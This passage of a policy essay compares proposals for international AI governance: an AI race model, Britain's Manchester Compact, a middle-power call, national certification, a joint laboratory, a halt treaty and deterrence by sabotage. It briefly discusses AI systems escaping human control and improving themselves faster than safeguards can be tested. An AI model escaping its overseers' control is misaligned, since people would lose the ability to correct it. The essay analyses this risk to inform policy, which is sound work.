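Barrett's model treats safety as something all states want but would rather have others provide. In an AI race, a state may also want to avoid precautions because they would help a rival win. Suppose two of the twenty states are competing for a prize worth 30, and precautions reduce a competitor's chance of winning by 25 percentage points. Joining would then lower each competitor's expected gain by another 7.5, so each would need a trade benefit above 10 to join, while the other 18 states would still join for anything above 2.5. A club could therefore fill up with states that have little influence on the danger.

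Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow it down by the same amount. The model also includes enmity, which is 0 if a team is just as happy to see a rival win safely and 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When two teams know each other's abilities, the leader's choice is:

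Precaution = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a precaution level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader took more care, the other team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can take every precaution.

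Armstrong and colleagues also found that, in their model, danger can rise when teams know more about each other's abilities, because a team that sees a close rival has a reason to hurry. That favors having inspectors report on precautions rather than on who is ahead. It is not an argument against inspections in general, since the model has no agreement for inspectors to enforce.

Two of the model's assumptions are exaggerated. It assumes a single winner, but several companies have stayed close to the frontier for years. It also assumes that every precaution slows development, but good security can protect a lead. The model's assumptions are most realistic if the winner would gain lasting dominance, and leaders who believe this have little reason to join a club in return for cheaper trade.

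### Britain's Manchester Compact

The most prominent proposal is Britain's. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Burnham said self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

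1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The proposal followed a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) sent to Burnham on 29 November. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute's directors as warning that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. AI already does much of the work of building AI. According to the letter, OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September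 at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, if AI systems did all the work of developing their successors, abilities could improve faster than anyone could measure them or test safeguards. The institute is uncertain how fast this process would be and thinks it could also slow down. Even so, to meet the first guardrail, developers would need a degree of control that the institute says nobody knows how to guarantee.

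Governments could check the second and third guardrails more easily, because a rule could require developers to report an incident within a fixed time or to give approved testers access before release. The fourth is too broad to test as written. The Prime Minister's Office has not said what would happen to a government or company that broke any of the four. It has promised that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Those details should show whether the Compact will contain rules that outsiders can check.

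Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could give smaller states a practical reason to take part.

Britain's main difficulty is getting the United States and China to join. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a Chatham House commentary, argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs both countries to take part. G20 members agree their texts by consensus, so either country could block or weaken the Compact. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, that the White House wanted the G20 to create no new bodies to oversee AI. President Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but called warnings that it threatens human existence a "HOAX", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*.

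Burnham thinks Britain can be an "honest broker" because of its expertise and relations with the EU, the United States and China. The four guardrails were probably chosen with this role in mind, since none of them limits what a country may build. But Britain would be asking other countries for checks that it does not require at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. A British law would affect few frontier developers apart from Google DeepMind, but it would show other governments what the guardrails mean in practice.

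### Agreements led by middle powers

Other governments would rather start without the two leading powers than wait for them. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint call with other governments. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Stanciuc counted 21 countries the next day, and the text remains open to others. Britain, France, Japan, China and the United States are not on the list.

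Besides mandatory tests before release, the signatories want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such a meeting would give governments a fixed occasion to decide how to respond, though the signatories do not say what governments could order. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. The board has no legal powers, but its members review how well each applies agreed banking standards.

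Middle powers have limited direct control over the danger, because an agreement without the United States and China could cover at most 18% of the compute added since 2022. Its members would have to use their own markets and supplies to influence foreign developers. The Netherlands, which signed the call, could make safety a condition of exporting chipmaking machines, and Germany and Spain could press for stricter enforcement of the EU's AI Act. A country that took any of these steps would lose some trade, and the United States could retaliate.

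Middle powers could still prepare standards that a later American or Chinese government might accept. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that these countries increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' calls at the UN but said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

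In June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a different coalition, led by the United States, to set rules and standards for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). The coalition would include most frontier developers and could offer members access to American chips, but it would probably leave China outside as a competitor.

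### National certification backed by trade limits

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed something close to a safety club in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would need to adopt minimum safety standards for civilian AI and enforce them on its developers. Certified countries would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and would stop selling those countries chips and other inputs.

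Aviation works in a broadly similar way. National authorities license airlines, and a UN agency audits how well those authorities do their work. An airline from a country with weak oversight can lose the right to fly to the United States or the EU.

Certification could work without inspectors in every laboratory, and it gives companies a reason to want their own government to regulate. It also fits the club calculation, because a country that refuses to join loses trade. But the threat of losing trade is weak against the largest powers. The United States designs most of the chips that members would withhold, and China could supply other outsiders. Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. A customer can download an open model from an uncertified country, and a factory can use AI to design a product that contains none. Trager and colleagues leave out military AI, so a government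 could avoid certification by moving a dangerous project into its defence ministry.

### A joint research body

Some researchers want states to build, or at least study, AI together. Their usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to which member states contribute according to their national income. In an essay in *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024), Elliot Jones asks what a CERN for AI might address.

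A joint laboratory's purpose determines how difficult it would be to create. A laboratory that only studied safety could publish most of its work, and rivals could join without giving up a lead. It would help every member to regulate AI but would not slow any of them down. A laboratory that built frontier models could reduce the race itself, because members would share the result whichever of them made the discovery. In the race model, this sharing lowers enmity. If each side valued a shared success at 80% of a success of its own, enmity would be 0.2, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 could take every precaution.

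A joint laboratory would require a great deal of trust between its members. They would have to agree on who could use the models, including for military purposes, and one spy could copy the weights. Companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on their own data centres would not welcome a public competitor. The laboratory would also be one more competitor in AI development unless its members stopped or limited their national projects.

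### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would strictly limit training compute to stop the AI race before anyone could win it. Member states, led by the United States and China, could pressure a state that refused to comply and, as a last resort, disable its facilities.

A halt depends more on what leaders believe than the other proposals do. Leaders who expect the first superintelligent system to obey its builder have a strong reason to break the treaty in secret. If they instead expect it to escape control no matter who builds it, they would see no advantage in being first, and even rivals would want the treaty to hold. The AI Security Institute's warning supports the second expectation but does not show how dangerous an uncontrolled system would be.

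Opponents point out that a halt would delay medicines and other benefits as well as dangers. The draft's supporters reply that existing models would remain legal and useful. This partly answers the objection, but a limit low enough to stay effective as methods improve would also stop many harmless projects. The last-resort clause is the draft's most dangerous part, because a state that trusted neither the inspectors nor their governments could regard an attack on its data centres as the start of a war.

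### Deterrence between rivals

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals could restrain each other without a treaty, through what they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one country came close to building a system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, then bomb data centres if those failed. Because each country would expect this, none would try to build such a system.

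This strategy is compared to nuclear deterrence, but it requires a country to act earlier and on weaker evidence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which everyone would notice. A country using this strategy has to act before its rival succeeds, when it is uncertain how close the rival is. It might strike too late, or attack an ordinary commercial project by mistake. The rival could also spread its training over many sites or hide copies of the model's weights.

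Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states reduce these dangers by making clear how they would respond to particular actions and by building data centres away from cities. These steps would require rivals to communicate. Deterrence also offers no protection against a system that escapes control before anyone considers it powerful enough to attack, so it could only supplement safety rules.

### Comparing the proposals

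| Proposal | Members | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree | Human control, openness, independent checks and beneficial use | None announced |
| Middle-power agreement | Any willing state | Common standards and shared incident reports | None yet, but members could use their markets and supplies |
| National certification | States that meet minimum standards | Regulating their own developers | Trade limits on uncertified states |
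| Joint research body | States that contribute | Funding and sharing research | Loss of access |
| Halt treaty | The US, China and as many others as possible | No training above fixed limits | Inspections, pressure and force as a last resort |
| Deterrence | None | No written duties | Sabotage by rivals |

The proposals with the strongest enforcement could restrain a state determined to race ahead on AI, but they are the hardest to start. States could combine them with weaker proposals that are easier to start. G20 members could begin by sharing incident reports under the Compact, and a smaller group could later attach trade benefits to the same standards. This order matters because the group needs agreed standards before it can penalise anyone for missing them.

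### Sovereignty, exclusion and delay

Governments that object on sovereignty grounds say each country should decide how to regulate its own technology, as G20 ministers affirmed in September 2026. One reply is that a country's freedom ends where its AI harms another country, the idea behind the Trail decision. Another is that states already accept outside checks in aviation so that their airlines can land abroad. As in aviation, certification would still let each government write its own laws.

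This reply is only partly convincing, because a small country that must accept a standard or lose its supply of chips has little choice, as Malaysia found when it negotiated its trade agreement with the United States. The objection would be weaker if members set the standards together, published them in advance and let an independent body decide who met them.

Poorer states also object that a club could cut them off from useful technology for failing to regulate AI, even though they did little to create the danger and often have no staff who could test a frontier model. They may depend on cheap Chinese models that a Western club would not certify. An AI club could follow the Montreal Protocol, which gave developing countries ten more years to meet its first limits and a fund, set up by richer members, to pay their extra costs. The club could also automatically certify any country without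 large data centres or frontier developers, since there would be little to regulate there.

The call from Norway and Finland includes access to scientific expertise for countries in all regions, and Kenya and South Africa signed it. Britain has offered its institute's help. Neither proposal has a dedicated fund yet like the one for the ozone layer.

Delay may be the most serious objection, since a treaty could take years and AI might begin to improve itself much sooner. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. Work done beforehand can still help governments act quickly when that happens. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention that requires states to notify others of accidents with effects across borders.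 They moved so fast partly because experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before. The standards promised before Miami could serve the same purpose for AI, if the first crisis leaves governments time to use them.
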